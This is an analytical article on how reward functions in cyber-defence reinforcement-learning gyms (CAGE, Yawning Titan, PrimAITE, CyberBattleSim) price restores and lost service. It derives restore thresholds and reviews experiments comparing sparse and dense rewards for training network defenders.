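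Rice and colleagues give the probabilities that govern the standard red agent. Once red has root on a host and has finished scanning its subnet, it is equally likely to choose Impact or DegradeServices, and both take two steps. If red spent all its time on one host and every Impact succeeded, it would complete an Impact every four steps on average, which would lose blue 2.5 points per step in operational zone A during mission A. Degraded services could add at most 3.3 points per step, if the user's local work failed every time. A Restore loses blue 17.7 points, so preventing these losses would make up for it in somewhere between three and seven steps.

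In Phase 1, the same Restore is expected to lose 4.3 points and saves between 0.25 and 0.58 points per step, so it breaks even after seven to seventeen steps. Red actually divides its time between the hosts it knows about, which lengthens both estimates, while users' visits to compromised services shorten them. In CAGE 2, the break-even point depends only on the type of host, not on what anyone is doing with it.

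Blue also receives a smaller penalty for cleaning an operational host in the last few steps before its mission, about a quarter of the penalty once the mission has started. Blue has no other quiet period to use because the simulated users are equally active throughout the episode, whereas an administrator would probably reset an office laptop overnight.

Restoring a machine also takes time, which the score does not directly penalise. Four of the five blue agents each defend one zone, but the fifth covers all three headquarters subnets, so when it spends five steps restoring one machine, none of the three gets a response. This lowers blue's score only if red uses the time to do damage.

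### Who loses the points

All five blue agents receive the same reward, so when the agent in restricted zone A closes the contractor link, the whole team loses points for the contractor's users who are cut off. This makes learning harder, because an agent at headquarters has no easy way to tell that another agent's firewall rule lowered its reward.

Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues, in *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, tried to fix this by splitting the total. In one version, each agent received a reward for its own actions and the state of its own subnet. In another, it received a mixture of individual and team rewards. Across five training runs with each design, the mixture led to clearly higher returns and faster learning. The researchers attributed the individual scheme's poor results to sparse feedback, particularly for agents with fewer responsibilities.

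There may be a second reason to keep the reward shared, although the experiment did not test it. Isolation often disrupts service for users on the other side of the link. An agent rewarded only for its own subnet could cut off its neighbours, and the resulting complaints would lower only another agent's score. A shared reward at least counts those complaints against the agent that caused them.

### Floors, traffic and separate users

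Like CAGE 4, the third CAGE Challenge measures service directly. Released in September 2022, it moved to a swarm of drones and scored blue on the traffic that the drones failed to deliver. This measures lost service more directly than a penalty on resets does, but it covers only messages and has no equivalent of a user who cannot work on their own machine.

PrimAITE, the simulator in the British transfer experiment, breaks the reward into components that a designer can combine. Separate components cover whether users can reach a web service and a database, whether an important file is intact, and whether the defender took an action. The defender can also receive a share of the simulated users' rewards. Designers can weight each user's share if they want the defender to prioritise some users over others, whereas CAGE 4 sets its weights by subnet.

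Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, a simulator built mainly for training attackers, sets a limit on lost service instead of a penalty for it. The defender loses the game if the network's availability falls below a minimum service level. On a network of 20 equally important machines with a minimum of 80%, the defender can have four machines offline at once without penalty, but taking a fifth offline ends the game.

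A floor matches the way many organisations write service agreements, and it prevents the defender from resetting everything all the time. But unless the designer adds an action cost, a defender that can lose four machines without breaching the floor has no incentive to lose only one. CAGE 4 counts every failure but sets no limit on lost service, so a large enough security gain can offset any amount of it.

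| Gym | What counts as lost service | Who notices it | What has no price |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 2 | A Restore, at a fixed price, and Impact on the operational server | Nobody; users have no tasks that can fail | Users' work; the difference between a busy host and an idle one |
| Yawning Titan, default reward | An isolation or a restore, at a fixed price | Nobody | How long an isolation lasts |
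| CAGE 4 | Failed local work and failed requests | The affected user, with a weight for the subnet and phase | Outages while users sleep; data theft; work lost in a reset |
| PrimAITE | Failed connections to a web service or a database | Individual users, whose rewards blue can share | Copying a file without altering it |
| CyberBattleSim, with a service floor | Availability below the minimum | Nobody; the simulator checks the total | Any outage above the floor |

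The omissions in the last column mostly favour one side, most clearly in the case of data theft. In CAGE 4, Red can scan, break in, and degrade or stop services, but it has no action for stealing data. The reward would be the same whether an intruder quietly copied a database and left or did nothing. Blue therefore has little reason to evict such an intruder from a user's machine, and the penalty for interrupting that user gives it some reason not to.

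Omitting the work lost in a reset has the opposite effect. The CAGE Challenge tutorial explains that a Restore returns the files that red altered to their previous state. The user then starts again on the next step, without losing unsaved documents or having to reinstall software. Penalties also add linearly, so five users who each fail once reduce blue's reward as much as one user in the same subnet who fails five times. A failed task leaves no backlog.

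CAGE 4's reward does not count staff time. In an organisation, somebody has to investigate alerts, approve resets and answer the phone when the payroll team cannot log in. CAGE 4 penalises the payroll team's failed work, but not the time spent answering its calls. An Analyse action takes two steps, which is a rough stand-in for investigation time because it keeps the agent busy. However, an agent with no other useful action to take can investigate every false alert without penalty.

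## When constant restoring maximises the reward

The best policy depends on the penalties for a compromised host and for a restore, how often the attacker gets in, and how soon blue finds out. In the opening example, the attacker broke into the toy server once per episode, but real attackers keep trying. A model with a single host and a persistent attacker shows when restoring at every step maximises the reward as written.

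### One host under repeated attack

At each step, red breaks into the host with probability $q$ if it is clean, and then blue either restores the host or leaves it alone. Blue loses $L$ points if the step ends with red on the host. Blue loses $c$ points for each restore, which always evicts red, but red can try again at the next step.

Suppose $L=1$, $c=0.5$ and $q=0.9$, the values Bates and colleagues use in one of their Yawning Titan experiments. A defender that sees each break-in immediately and restores only in response will restore in 90% of steps and lose 0.45 points per step on average. A defender that sees nothing and restores at every step loses 0.50. One that never restores loses 1.00, because red gets in almost immediately and stays.

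A defender with no detection cannot do better than constant restoring here, because skipping one restore saves $c = 0.5$ points but loses $qL = 0.9$ on average. More generally, constant restoring is the best blind schedule whenever $c \le qL$. The host may do no useful work between resets, but the reward deducts only 0.5 points per step for that.

Now suppose red succeeds only 10% of the time. If blue last restored the host $k$ steps ago, red has had $k$ chances to get in since then, so the probability that it holds the host is $1-(1-q)^k$. A defender that restores every $n$ steps pays for one restore per cycle and risks an intruder in the other $n-1$ steps. Its average loss per step is

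$$C(n) = \frac{1}{n}\left[c + L\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-(1-q)^k\right)\right]$$

| Restore every | Expected loss over one cycle | Average loss per step |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 2 steps | 0.5 + 0.1 | 0.300 |
| 3 steps | 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.19 | 0.263 |
| 4 steps | 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.19 + 0.271 | 0.265 |
| 5 steps | 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.19 + 0.271 + 0.344 | 0.281 |

The best schedule restores every third step, and constant restoring loses nearly twice as much reward. A defender that saw every break-in immediately would lose only 0.05 per step.

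Applying the condition $c \le qL$ to a single host with CAGE 2's published penalties shows that restoring a server at every step can at best avoid as much penalty as it incurs, and only if the attacker succeeds at every step. Restoring a user machine at every step always incurs more penalty than it avoids. If constant restoring increases the reward in CAGE 2, it must be by preventing what an intruder would go on to do elsewhere in the network.

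### The restore threshold

Blue rarely knows for certain whether red is on a host. Let $b$ be the probability that it is, given everything blue has observed, and let $D$ be the future loss that a restore averts if red really is there. Restoring is worthwhile when $bD > c$, or

$$b > \frac{c}{D}$$

$D$ depends on how quickly red would return and on when blue would otherwise have evicted it. If blue would otherwise never act, one restore gives an average of $1/q$ clean steps, so $D = L/q$. That is 10 points when $q=0.1$ but only 1.1 when $q=0.9$. Against a very persistent attacker, each restore gains little time, so blue has to restore repeatedly.

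If blue would soon restore the host anyway, $D$ is smaller. In the blind schedule above, waiting one more step loses an expected $b$ points but postpones every later restore by a step, which saves the average loss of 0.263 points per step. Blue should therefore restore once $b$ passes 26.3%. The best schedule waits at 10% and 19% and restores at 27.1%. In the rule, $D$ is about 1.9 points, 1 for the current step plus 0.9 for later losses.

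$D$ also shrinks as an episode nears its end. At the last step $D = L$, so with these reward values blue should restore only if red is more likely than not to be on the host.

### What blue sees, and when

Suppose an alarm sounds in 80% of steps when red is on the host and in 10% of steps when it is not. Blue knows the host was clean at the start of the step.

| | Probability of compromise if the alarm sounds | Probability if it stays silent |
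|---|---|---|
| Red succeeds 10% of the time | 47% | 2% |
| Red succeeds 90% of the time | 99% | 67% |

Blue should follow the alarm against the occasional attacker, restoring when it sounds and waiting when it does not. Against the persistent attacker, red is still present with probability two-thirds when the alarm is silent, which is above the threshold of about one half for restoring. Blue should therefore restore whether or not the alarm sounds, so it gains nothing from the alarm.

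False alarms weaken the signal. If the alarm sounded in 40% of clean steps, the 47% in the table would fall to 18%, which is too low to justify a restore. Better detection also raises the threshold, because a defender that expects to see any intruder clearly at the next step has more reason to wait. With $q=0.1$, the threshold rises from 26% for a blind defender to about 34% for one that will have perfect information from the next step onwards.

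Blue's observation generally arrives at the end of a step, so blue finds out about a break-in one step late. Red takes $1/q$ steps on average to get in, and blue loses $L$ on the last of them. Blue then spends one step on a restore, with a penalty of $c$, so the average loss per step is $q(L+c)/(1+q)$.

| Policy | Loss per step, $q=0.9$ | Loss per step, $q=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Restore as soon as red gets in | 0.45 | 0.05 |
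| Restore one step after red gets in | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Restore at every step | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best blind schedule | 0.50 (every step) | 0.26 (every third step) |
| Never restore | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A defender that restores constantly earns more reward against the persistent attacker than one with a perfect but late alarm. The attacker gets in so often that waiting for evidence loses more reward than restoring without it.

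All these figures are calculated with red moving first. If blue moves first, red can break in straight after a restore, so the step may still end with a compromised host. With $q=0.9$, constant restoring then loses 1.40 per step (0.5 for the restore and 0.9 for the break-in), while never restoring still loses 1.00. Constant restoring therefore goes from being the best policy on this host to being the worst.

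### Several hosts

When a defender protects several hosts, restoring one of them at every step can maximise the reward, even if restoring the same host at every step would be wasteful. Suppose red attacks three hosts independently, each with $q=0.1$, and blue has no detection. The best schedule in the first table restores a host every third step. Blue can follow this schedule for all three hosts by restoring them in rotation, so it restores a host at every step and no policy scores better.

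Larger networks lower the attack rate at which constant restoring maximises the reward. At $q=0.01$, the best blind schedule for one host is a restore every ten steps. On a network of thirteen such hosts, blue would need 1.3 restores per step to follow that schedule. Most gyms allow only one action per step, so restoring at every step is the closest blue can get.

Real attackers use one host to reach the next, so $D$ must also include the losses red would cause elsewhere, which makes it larger. Take a CAGE 2 user machine on which red certainly has root, with five steps left in the episode. Evicting red saves 0.5 points on the machine itself, half the penalty for restoring it. Restoring still increases the expected reward if it lowers the chance of one Impact by more than 5 percentage points. If blue is only 50% sure that red is there, this threshold rises to 15 percentage points.

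Bates and colleagues list the penalty for Restore among the sources of bias in the CAGE 2 reward. They argue that it encourages agents to restore servers, even though red has to go through user machines to reach the operational server. The best policy for that reward would still account for this route, since $D$ includes whatever red does later. Their objection is stronger when applied to training, because an agent has to discover that a 0.1-point problem on a user machine leads to a 10-point one many steps later, and discounting weakens that connection.

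### Two actions in Yawning Titan

The simplest published experiment, the basic version of *Less is more?*, is very close to the one-host model. Blue can only scan the network or restore a node. The nodes form a line, and red always enters at the same node and can spread only from a node it already holds. Red attacks in a random 90% of steps, and its attacks always succeed. Red moves first in the standard turn order.

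Neither of blue's actions can prevent the first break-in, but blue can restore the entry node at every step, which sends red back outside the network. Red then holds one node partway through 90% of steps and none in the other 10%, an average of 0.9 compromised nodes per step. This is the best possible ground truth score, which counts nodes compromised during a step as well as those compromised at the end. Network size makes no difference because red never gets past the first node.

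Blue can achieve this without detecting red. As on the toy server, constant restoring scores a perfect 100 over 100 steps under a sparse reward with no penalty for restoring, although red was on the network in about 90 of them. With a penalty of 1 point per compromised node and 0.5 per restore, constant restoring scores −50 and is still the best policy. If blue waited to see a break-in before responding, red could use the extra step to take a second node, so waiting would lose more than the 0.71 in the one-host table.

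The turn order matters here too. Bates and colleagues also tested an order that alternates between red-first and blue-first steps, so red moves twice in a row and then blue moves twice. They describe the optimum as non-trivial and do not give it, but the same reasoning gives one for the two-action version. Red's two moves take 1.8 nodes on average, and blue's two moves can clean both. Red-first steps therefore average 1.8 compromised nodes and blue-first steps 0.9, for an overall average of 1.35. The best agents they trained on a ten-node network scored 1.34.

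When blue can also place decoys and moves first, it can stop red from getting in, and the optimum falls to zero. Constant restoring is the best policy in the standard setting partly because the designers didn't give blue these advantages.

### Shaping rewards and action costs

Designers often add rewards to speed up learning, without meaning to change the goal. This practice, called reward shaping, can backfire. In one early experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for progress towards its destination, and learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus again and again.

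Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 which additions are safe. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following reward when the network moves from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

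Blue cannot influence the starting state, so if the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, every policy receives the same total from the added rewards, and they do not change which policy is best.

On the single host, let a clean state have a potential of 0 and a compromised state a potential of −5, without discounting. Blue loses 5 points when red breaks in and regains them when it evicts red. This gives an inexperienced agent quick feedback, but the agent cannot gain by repeatedly letting red in and evicting it. It could if each eviction earned a 5-point bonus with no matching penalty for the break-in. When $q=0.9$, a defender that restored on sight would then earn 4.5 points per step from the bonus, while one that kept red out with a decoy would earn nothing from it.

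An action cost does not have the required potential-based form. When blue restores a clean host, the host stays clean, just as it would if blue had waited. A potential-based reward must therefore be the same for both actions, but an action cost penalises only the restore. Over the episode, the penalties add up to $c$ times the number of restores, which blue controls.

The best policy for a blind defender with $L=1$ and $q=0.9$ depends on the penalty for restoring. It is constant restoring up to a penalty of 0.9, less frequent restoring between 0.9 and 1.11, and no restoring above 1.11. With instant detection, the best policy at every penalty between 0 and 1.11 is to restore as soon as a compromise is detected.

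That second case shows that an action cost can be harmless in a particular network. Ng and his co-authors also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in general. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this proof needs an assumption about which transitions between states are possible, and that later work reached a similar result from weaker assumptions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises every change to a reward that preserves the best policies in a given task.

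Bates and colleagues cite the 1999 result as a warning that other added rewards may lead an agent away from the best solution. Whether a restore penalty does this depends on how the designer defines the original task. The penalty distorts the task if the only goal is a clean network. But if the organisation also needs its machines to work, leaving out the penalty distorts the task, because the cost of restoring is part of it.

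They also question whether a designer could construct a suitable potential when blue sees only part of the network. The cancellation doesn't depend on what blue sees, so a simulator could compute the potentials from the true state during training. It is unclear, though, whether an agent would learn much from rewards for events it cannot observe.

### Costly response before and beyond the gyms

Security researchers were weighing the cost of a response long before these gyms existed. *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, by Lee, Fan and colleagues, dates from around 2000. Its section *Cost Factors and Metrics* defines damage cost as the harm an attack does when detection is absent or ineffective, and response cost as the cost of acting on an alarm. The paper also includes operational cost, the cost of running the detection system, which most gym rewards leave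 out. *A credible cost-sensitive model for intrusion response selection* states that such systems usually aim to ensure that a response does not cost more than the intrusion.

Debar (2015), in *Towards a quantitative approach to attack response*, presents an index of the return on a response, which he credits to Kheir and colleagues:

$$\text{RORI} = \frac{(IC_b - RC) - OC}{CD + OC} \times 100$$

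$IC_b$ is the impact of the intrusion if nobody responds, $RC$ the combined impact of the intrusion and the response, $OC$ the cost of setting up the response, and $CD$ its collateral damage. If an intrusion has an impact of 100, and a response with a setup cost of 10 and collateral damage of 20 reduces the combined impact to 30, the index is 200%. Doing nothing gives zero divided by zero, so the formula cannot rank the option that a defender should choose most of the time. Unlike the restore threshold, it also leaves out the chance that there is no intrusion. Debar notes that $IC_b$ and $RC$ are hard to estimate in absolute terms, a difficulty that a gym designer avoids by choosing the numbers.

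Models that follow a system over time resemble the gyms more closely. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025) considers a system that is normal, under attack or failed, and a defender that can wait, defend or reset. If the defender always knows the state, only three of the 27 possible policies can be optimal, and none of them resets a normal system. Resetting at every stage costs $c_R$ per stage, whereas resetting at the first sign of attack costs $p_A c_R/(1+p_A)$, where $p_A$ is the chance that an attack begins. The second cost is less than half the first whenever $p_A < 1$. A journal rejected the manuscript in 2010 because its reviewers found the model too simple to be of practical use, and Kreidl posted it essentially unreviewed, but this result is easy to check by hand.

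Kreidl's model also allows a reset to fail, whereas restores in CAGE 2 and Yawning Titan always work. Unreliable resets favour early action, because a defender that waits for a full security failure may be unable to recover from it. Suppose an attack begins in 1% of stages and, once under way, has a 50% chance of succeeding in each stage. Resetting at the first sign of attack is then better than waiting for the failure whenever resets work less than 98% of the time, whatever the costs are. A gym with perfect restores therefore leaves out one of the better reasons for restoring early.

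Kreidl also shows why a security metric alone is a poor guide to the best policy. If resets are reliable, a system that is reset at the first sign of attack never fails, so its mean time to failure is infinite. This policy can still have a higher cost than the alternative when attacks are frequent and an unfinished attack does little harm. The ground truth score in Yawning Titan has the same limitation. It leaves out the cost of restores, so constant restoring gets the maximum score.

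Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, drop the assumption that the defender knows the state. They treat recovery as a machine replacement problem, a classic operations research question about when to replace equipment that may have broken. Several servers run copies of the same service, and each has a controller that receives only intrusion alerts. Leaving a compromised server alone costs $\eta$ per step and a recovery costs 1, with $\eta$ at least 1. This is the one-host model with $L=\eta$ and $c=1$, plus the possibility that a server crashes.

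They prove that the best policy is to recover a server once the probability of compromise reaches a threshold. The proof assumes, among other things, that serious alerts become more likely during an intrusion. If the system also recovers every server on a fixed timetable, the threshold rises as the next scheduled recovery approaches. This is because the scheduled recovery will evict the intruder anyway, which makes $D$ in the one-host model smaller.

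Threshold policies also appear in the same researchers' work on optimal stopping, the problem of choosing the best moment to act when waiting brings more information but also more risk. In *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021), the defender can intervene only once, so it cannot restore constantly. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021) allows several interventions.

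Adding servers makes the best policy much harder to compute. In an example from *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025), the defender chooses which of $K$ servers to recover at each step, and each server is either compromised or not. Thirteen servers have 8,192 possible combinations of these states, so the paper's method approximates the best policy.

Even with one server, a general learning algorithm can fail to find a simple rule. Hammar and Stadler computed the exact optimum for a server with a compulsory recovery every five steps, an average cost of 0.12 per step. Three of the four methods that searched only among threshold policies matched it. PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm widely used to train gym defenders, was not restricted to threshold policies and reached 0.18, 50% above the optimum.

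## Experiments that retrain defenders under different rewards

A designer who has worked out the best policy for a reward still can't be sure that training will reach it. On a single server, PPO settled at a cost 50% above the optimum. Researchers can test what a reward does in practice by training new defenders from scratch under different rewards while keeping the network, attacker and algorithm fixed. The defenders' returns are not comparable because each is calculated from a different reward, so the experiment also needs a common measure. The choice of measure can change which reward comes out ahead.

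### Rescaled penalties in CAGE 2

In 2023, Bates and colleagues trained defenders on altered rewards and scored the same behaviour with the original CAGE 2 formula. They started from the competition's winning agent, which combines PPO with a fixed rule that picks the most effective decoy for each host. For every reward they trained 15 defenders for 75,000 episodes each, once against the attacker that heads straight for the operational server and once against the one that works through each subnet in turn. They then tested the defenders over 1,000 episodes.

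The table shows which number replaced each of the original reward values, and the average score over 100 steps.

| Training reward | 0 becomes | −0.1 becomes | −1 becomes | −10 becomes | Direct attacker | Meandering attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | −0.1 | −1 | −10 | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| Normalised | 0 | −0.01 | −0.1 | −1 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| Scaled tenfold | 0 | −1 | −10 | −100 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
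| Scaled disproportionately | 0 | −0.1 | −10 | −100 | −15.7 | −42.2 |
| Small positive reward | +0.1 | −0.1 | −1 | −10 | −15.5 | −17.0 |
| Large positive reward | +1 | −0.1 | −1 | −10 | −15.8 | −17.2 |
| Original plus curiosity | 0 | −0.1 | −1 | −10 | −18.1 | −19.0 |

Among the rescaled penalties, only the two scores near −43 differed significantly from the baseline. The more surprising of the two came from the normalised reward, which divides every penalty by ten. This keeps the ratios between penalties the same, so the best policies are unchanged, yet the defenders finished almost 27 points worse than the baseline. The difference must therefore come from training. Normalised rewards also slowed learning against the direct attacker, which Bates and colleagues attribute to a signal too weak to learn from efficiently.

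Disproportionate scaling does change the relative sizes of the penalties. Blue still loses 0.1 points for each step that red has root on a user machine, but every 1-point penalty becomes 10 points. If that includes the penalty for Restore, resetting a user machine takes a full 100-step episode to break even instead of ten steps. A defender that followed this reward closely would leave red on the user machines, giving the meandering attacker time to explore. This fits the results, in which the defenders trailed the baseline by 1.2 points over 30 steps, 7.4 over 50 and 25.2 over 100. However, the normalised defenders fell behind in the same pattern with no change in relative penalties, so training problems may explain both results.

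Replacing 0 with a positive reward also changes the trade-offs between penalties. With the large bonus, blue loses 1.1 points for each step that a single user machine stays compromised on an otherwise clean network, so restoring that machine makes up for its own penalty within two steps. The scores barely changed, and Bates and colleagues found no significant improvement. They also tested whether rewarding steps without visible trouble would teach the defenders to avoid scanning suspicious machines, and it didn't.

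Curiosity is a bonus that the agent generates for itself when an extra neural network wrongly predicts its next observation, which encourages it to try unfamiliar things. Curiosity had helped the winners of CAGE 1 a lot. In the patched version of CAGE 2, it lowered the average score and raised the standard deviation against the direct attacker from 5.5 to 10.0. Bates and colleagues suggest that the bug fixes and the decoy rule had left the agent little to discover through curiosity.

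When an experiment like this scores every defender with the CAGE 2 formula, it can show that another reward is a better way to train for the original objective, but not that the objective was wrong, because a defender that protected the network better by some other standard would get a lower score.

### The ground truth score

For their later experiments, Bates and colleagues replaced the formula with a count of compromised machines. The count had to include the break-ins that ordinary rewards miss. Suppose the network is clean, red takes one node, and blue restores it before the step ends. The reward at the end of the step is the same as if red had done nothing. The ground truth score therefore takes the larger of two counts:

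$$\text{Score}_{GT}(t) = \max\left(m_t^{\text{intra}},\; m_t^{\text{end}}\right)$$

Here $m_t^{\text{intra}}$ is the number of nodes red holds after the first agent has moved in step $t$, and $m_t^{\text{end}}$ is the number it holds at the end of the step. The score in the example above is 1, compared with 0 for a step in which red stays idle. In the paper's example, red holds three nodes after its move and two after blue's response, so the score is $\max(3,2)=3$. Lower scores are better, and the published figures are averages per step.

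*Less is more?*, the 2025 preprint of this work, describes the score slightly differently, as a deduction of 1 point for any step in which red holds a node. Under that rule no step could score below −1, but the preprint's scores go down to −26.48. They also match the later paper's node counts with the sign reversed, so the researchers were evidently counting nodes from the start.

The score does not depend on the training reward, so it is a fair way to compare rewards by how many machines red reached. It leaves out the cost of restores and counts a laptop the same as an operational server.

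### Five rewards in Yawning Titan

The preprint compared three rewards, and the full paper, which Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis presented at the ICML conference in 2026, compared five.

| Reward | Yawning Titan, per step | MiniCAGE, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if red holds no node | +1 if red holds no node and is still in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if red holds every node | −1 if red performs Impact on the operational server |
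| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 for each node red holds | Not tested |
| Complex dense negative | −1 for each node red holds, plus action costs | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

The complex dense reward for Yawning Titan deducts 0.5 points for a restore, 0.25 for a decoy, 0.1 for doing nothing and none for scanning. Bates and colleagues describe it as a charitable simplification of the rewards in existing gyms. They admit that the decoy penalty is arbitrary, except that it is smaller than the restore penalty because restoring a whole node is more disruptive than disturbing one of its services.

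The Yawning Titan networks were lines of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 nodes. They faced the relentless attacker described earlier, which attacks in 90% of steps and never fails. The researchers trained with red moving first, with blue moving first, and with an alternating order that started with a random side in each episode. They trained 25 defenders for every combination and tested each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The whole project took about 1,478 processor-days.

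These are the ground truth scores for PPO when blue can scan, restore and place decoys, averaged over the three turn orders.

| Training reward | 2 nodes | 5 nodes | 10 nodes | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 6.58 | 2.00 |
| Sparse positive | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 1.87 | 9.75 | 2.69 |
| Complex dense negative | 0.85 | 8.73 (misprint) | 4.03 | 8.46 | 16.06 | 6.21 |
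| Dense negative | 0.98 | 1.28 | 3.21 | 8.19 | 17.78 | 6.29 |
| Sparse negative | 1.19 | 3.59 | 7.47 | 12.43 | 26.76 | 10.29 |

The entry of 8.73 nodes held by red under the complex dense reward must be wrong, because the network has only five nodes. The paper's overall average of 6.21 for that reward implies a value of about 1.65 for five nodes, which is plausible. The error does not seem to affect the main comparison, in which red holds about a third as many nodes under the best sparse reward as under the complex dense one.

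The advantage is small on small networks and grows with network size. In a two-node network, all five rewards give scores between 0.60 and 1.19. Training with DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action instead of learning a policy directly, gave a similar overall ranking. The average scores were 1.12 for sparse positive-negative, 1.48 for sparse positive, 3.80 for dense negative, 5.44 for complex dense negative and 5.98 for sparse negative.

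### Same best policy, different training results

Bates and colleagues argue that dense rewards bias agents towards worse solutions. In the standard turn order, though, constantly restoring the entry node is the best policy under both the sparse positive and the dense negative reward. It is also the best policy under the complex dense reward when blue can only scan or restore.

On the 50-node network with those two actions, all 25 defenders found this policy under each of the two rewards given for a clean network. Only 2 of 25 found it under the dense negative reward, and 4 of 25 under the complex dense one. The dense rewards favoured the right behaviour, but PPO usually failed to learn it. This is still a drawback of the dense rewards, but changing the training method could fix it just as easily as changing the reward.

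The sparse negative reward fails for a different reason. Blue loses a point only when red holds every node, so a clean network earns the same reward as one that red has almost entirely taken over. If red moves first, a defender could restore the last node in a 50-node line at every step and earn a perfect return while red kept the other 49. In training with red moving first and decoys available, the sparse negative defenders similarly earned an average return of 0.0, the best possible, while red held 9.3 nodes per step. As with any penalty on rare disasters, the defender also gets less signal to learn from as it improves.

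Turn order had a large effect on defenders trained under every reward. With red first and decoys available, the sparse positive and sparse positive-negative defenders reached the optimum of 0.90 in all 25 runs on the 50-node network, while no dense-trained defender did. In the alternating order, where red can move twice in a row, red held an average of 18.0 of the 50 nodes against sparse positive-negative defenders, 27.0 against sparse positive defenders, and 32.4 and 31.4 against the two dense-trained defenders. The best individual sparse runs scored 0.94, so a good policy exists, but training rarely found one. Bates and colleagues call the alternating order the most realistic of the three and recommend it as the default for evaluation.

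The paper states that the best PPO defenders came from one of the two sparse rewards with a positive component in every Yawning Titan configuration, and that the same holds for DQN. Its appendix contains exceptions:

- When blue moves first and has only scan and restore, the dense negative reward gives the best result on 50 nodes, at 8.30 against 12.68 for sparse positive and 14.31 for sparse positive-negative.
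- When DQN trains a defender that moves first with decoys available, the dense negative reward averages 0.77 across network sizes, against 1.25 for sparse positive-negative and 2.12 for sparse positive.

*Less is more?* explains the exception for PPO. When blue moves first and has no decoys, it cannot stop red from breaking in after blue's move. The network ends a step clean only if blue has just cleaned it and red then stays idle, which happens in at most 10% of steps. Blue therefore rarely receives the sparse positive reward and learns little from it. Under the dense reward, blue still scores better for holding red to three nodes than for letting it take thirty.

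### Sign, size and sparsity

All the rewards that did badly in Yawning Titan contain only penalties, so the others might have done better because they use positive numbers. Bates and colleagues (2026) tested this on a ten-node network with two more rewards. One subtracts 1 from the sparse positive reward, so blue receives 0 for a clean step and −1 otherwise. The other makes the dense reward positive by giving blue 1 point for each node that red does not hold.

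When red moved first and only scan and restore were available, the sparse reward and its negative version each reached the optimum in all 25 runs. The positive dense reward reached it in 15 runs and the negative dense reward in 12. In the alternating order with decoys, the sparse reward scored 0.99 and its negative version 1.22, while the positive dense reward scored 6.80 and the negative dense reward 6.33. The sign of the reward therefore mattered much less than its structure.

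"Sparse" is a slightly misleading name for that structure. The negative version of the sparse reward penalises blue at every step on which red holds any node, which for a poor defender is nearly every step. Unlike the dense reward, it gives the same penalty whether red holds one node or ten. Frequent feedback can work here, as long as blue gets it only for the goal itself.

A follow-up looked at adding constants to the reward. Blue received $1-c$ for a clean step and $-c$ otherwise, with $c$ ranging from −0.5 to 1.5. As with any constant in an episode of fixed length, this leaves the best policy alone, but it changed the results considerably at first. PPO learns a policy alongside a running estimate of future reward, and in the implementation the researchers used, one limit on the size of each update covered both. A constant makes the estimates large. If red holds everything indefinitely,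 the estimated value is

$$V = -\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

which is −12.5 for $c=1$ and the discount factor of 0.92 in this experiment, and 0 for $c=0$. Large targets produce large errors in the estimate, and correcting those errors uses up the limit and leaves little room to improve the policy. Bates and colleagues gave the policy and the estimate separate networks and separate limits and retuned some settings, after which the constant mattered much less.

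That repair to PPO affected results more than some reward changes did. When blue moved first on a ten-node network and could only scan and restore, agents trained with the ordinary sparse positive reward reached the optimum in 10 of 25 runs with the original PPO and in all 25 with the modified version.

The same mechanism could explain part of the trouble with dense rewards, although the experiments do not test it. By the same formula, a ten-node network that red holds completely has a value of −125 under the dense negative reward, ten times larger than −12.5, and a 50-node network has a value of −625. The dense reward's disadvantage also grows with the network. A control could divide the dense penalty by the number of nodes, or train defenders on the dense rewards with the modified PPO. The reported shift experiment covers only the sparse positive family. Smaller numbers do not always help,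 since dividing the penalties by ten ruined the defenders against the meandering attacker in the 2023 results on CAGE 2.

### A narrower gap in MiniCAGE

Bates and colleagues repeated the comparison in MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2 with its bugs fixed, against the attacker that takes the shortest route.

| Training reward | Average score, PPO | 95% confidence interval | Worst 5% of results |
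|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 1.29 | 1.24–1.34 | 3.11 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 1.35 | 1.23–1.48 | 2.93 |
| Standard CAGE 2 reward | 1.41 | 1.31–1.51 | 2.02 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 | 2.66–2.87 | 3.64 |

Red held 0.12 fewer machines per step, or about 9% fewer, against defenders trained on the sparse positive reward than against those trained on the standard reward, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The standard reward did much better in the worst 5% of results, where red held about two machines instead of three. With DQN, the sparse positive reward again had the better average (1.48 machines against 1.57) but the worse result in the worst cases (2.97 against 2.32).

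Bates and colleagues claim in their lay summary for the conference that sparse rewards produce lower-risk defenders that train far more reproducibly, and that the advantage grows with the size and realism of the environment. The advantage does grow with size in Yawning Titan. But in MiniCAGE, the more realistic of the two simulators, it is much smaller on average and the worst-case ranking reverses. The spread between PPO training runs, on the paper's normalised measure, was also smaller for the standard reward (0.31) than for the sparse positive reward (0.46).

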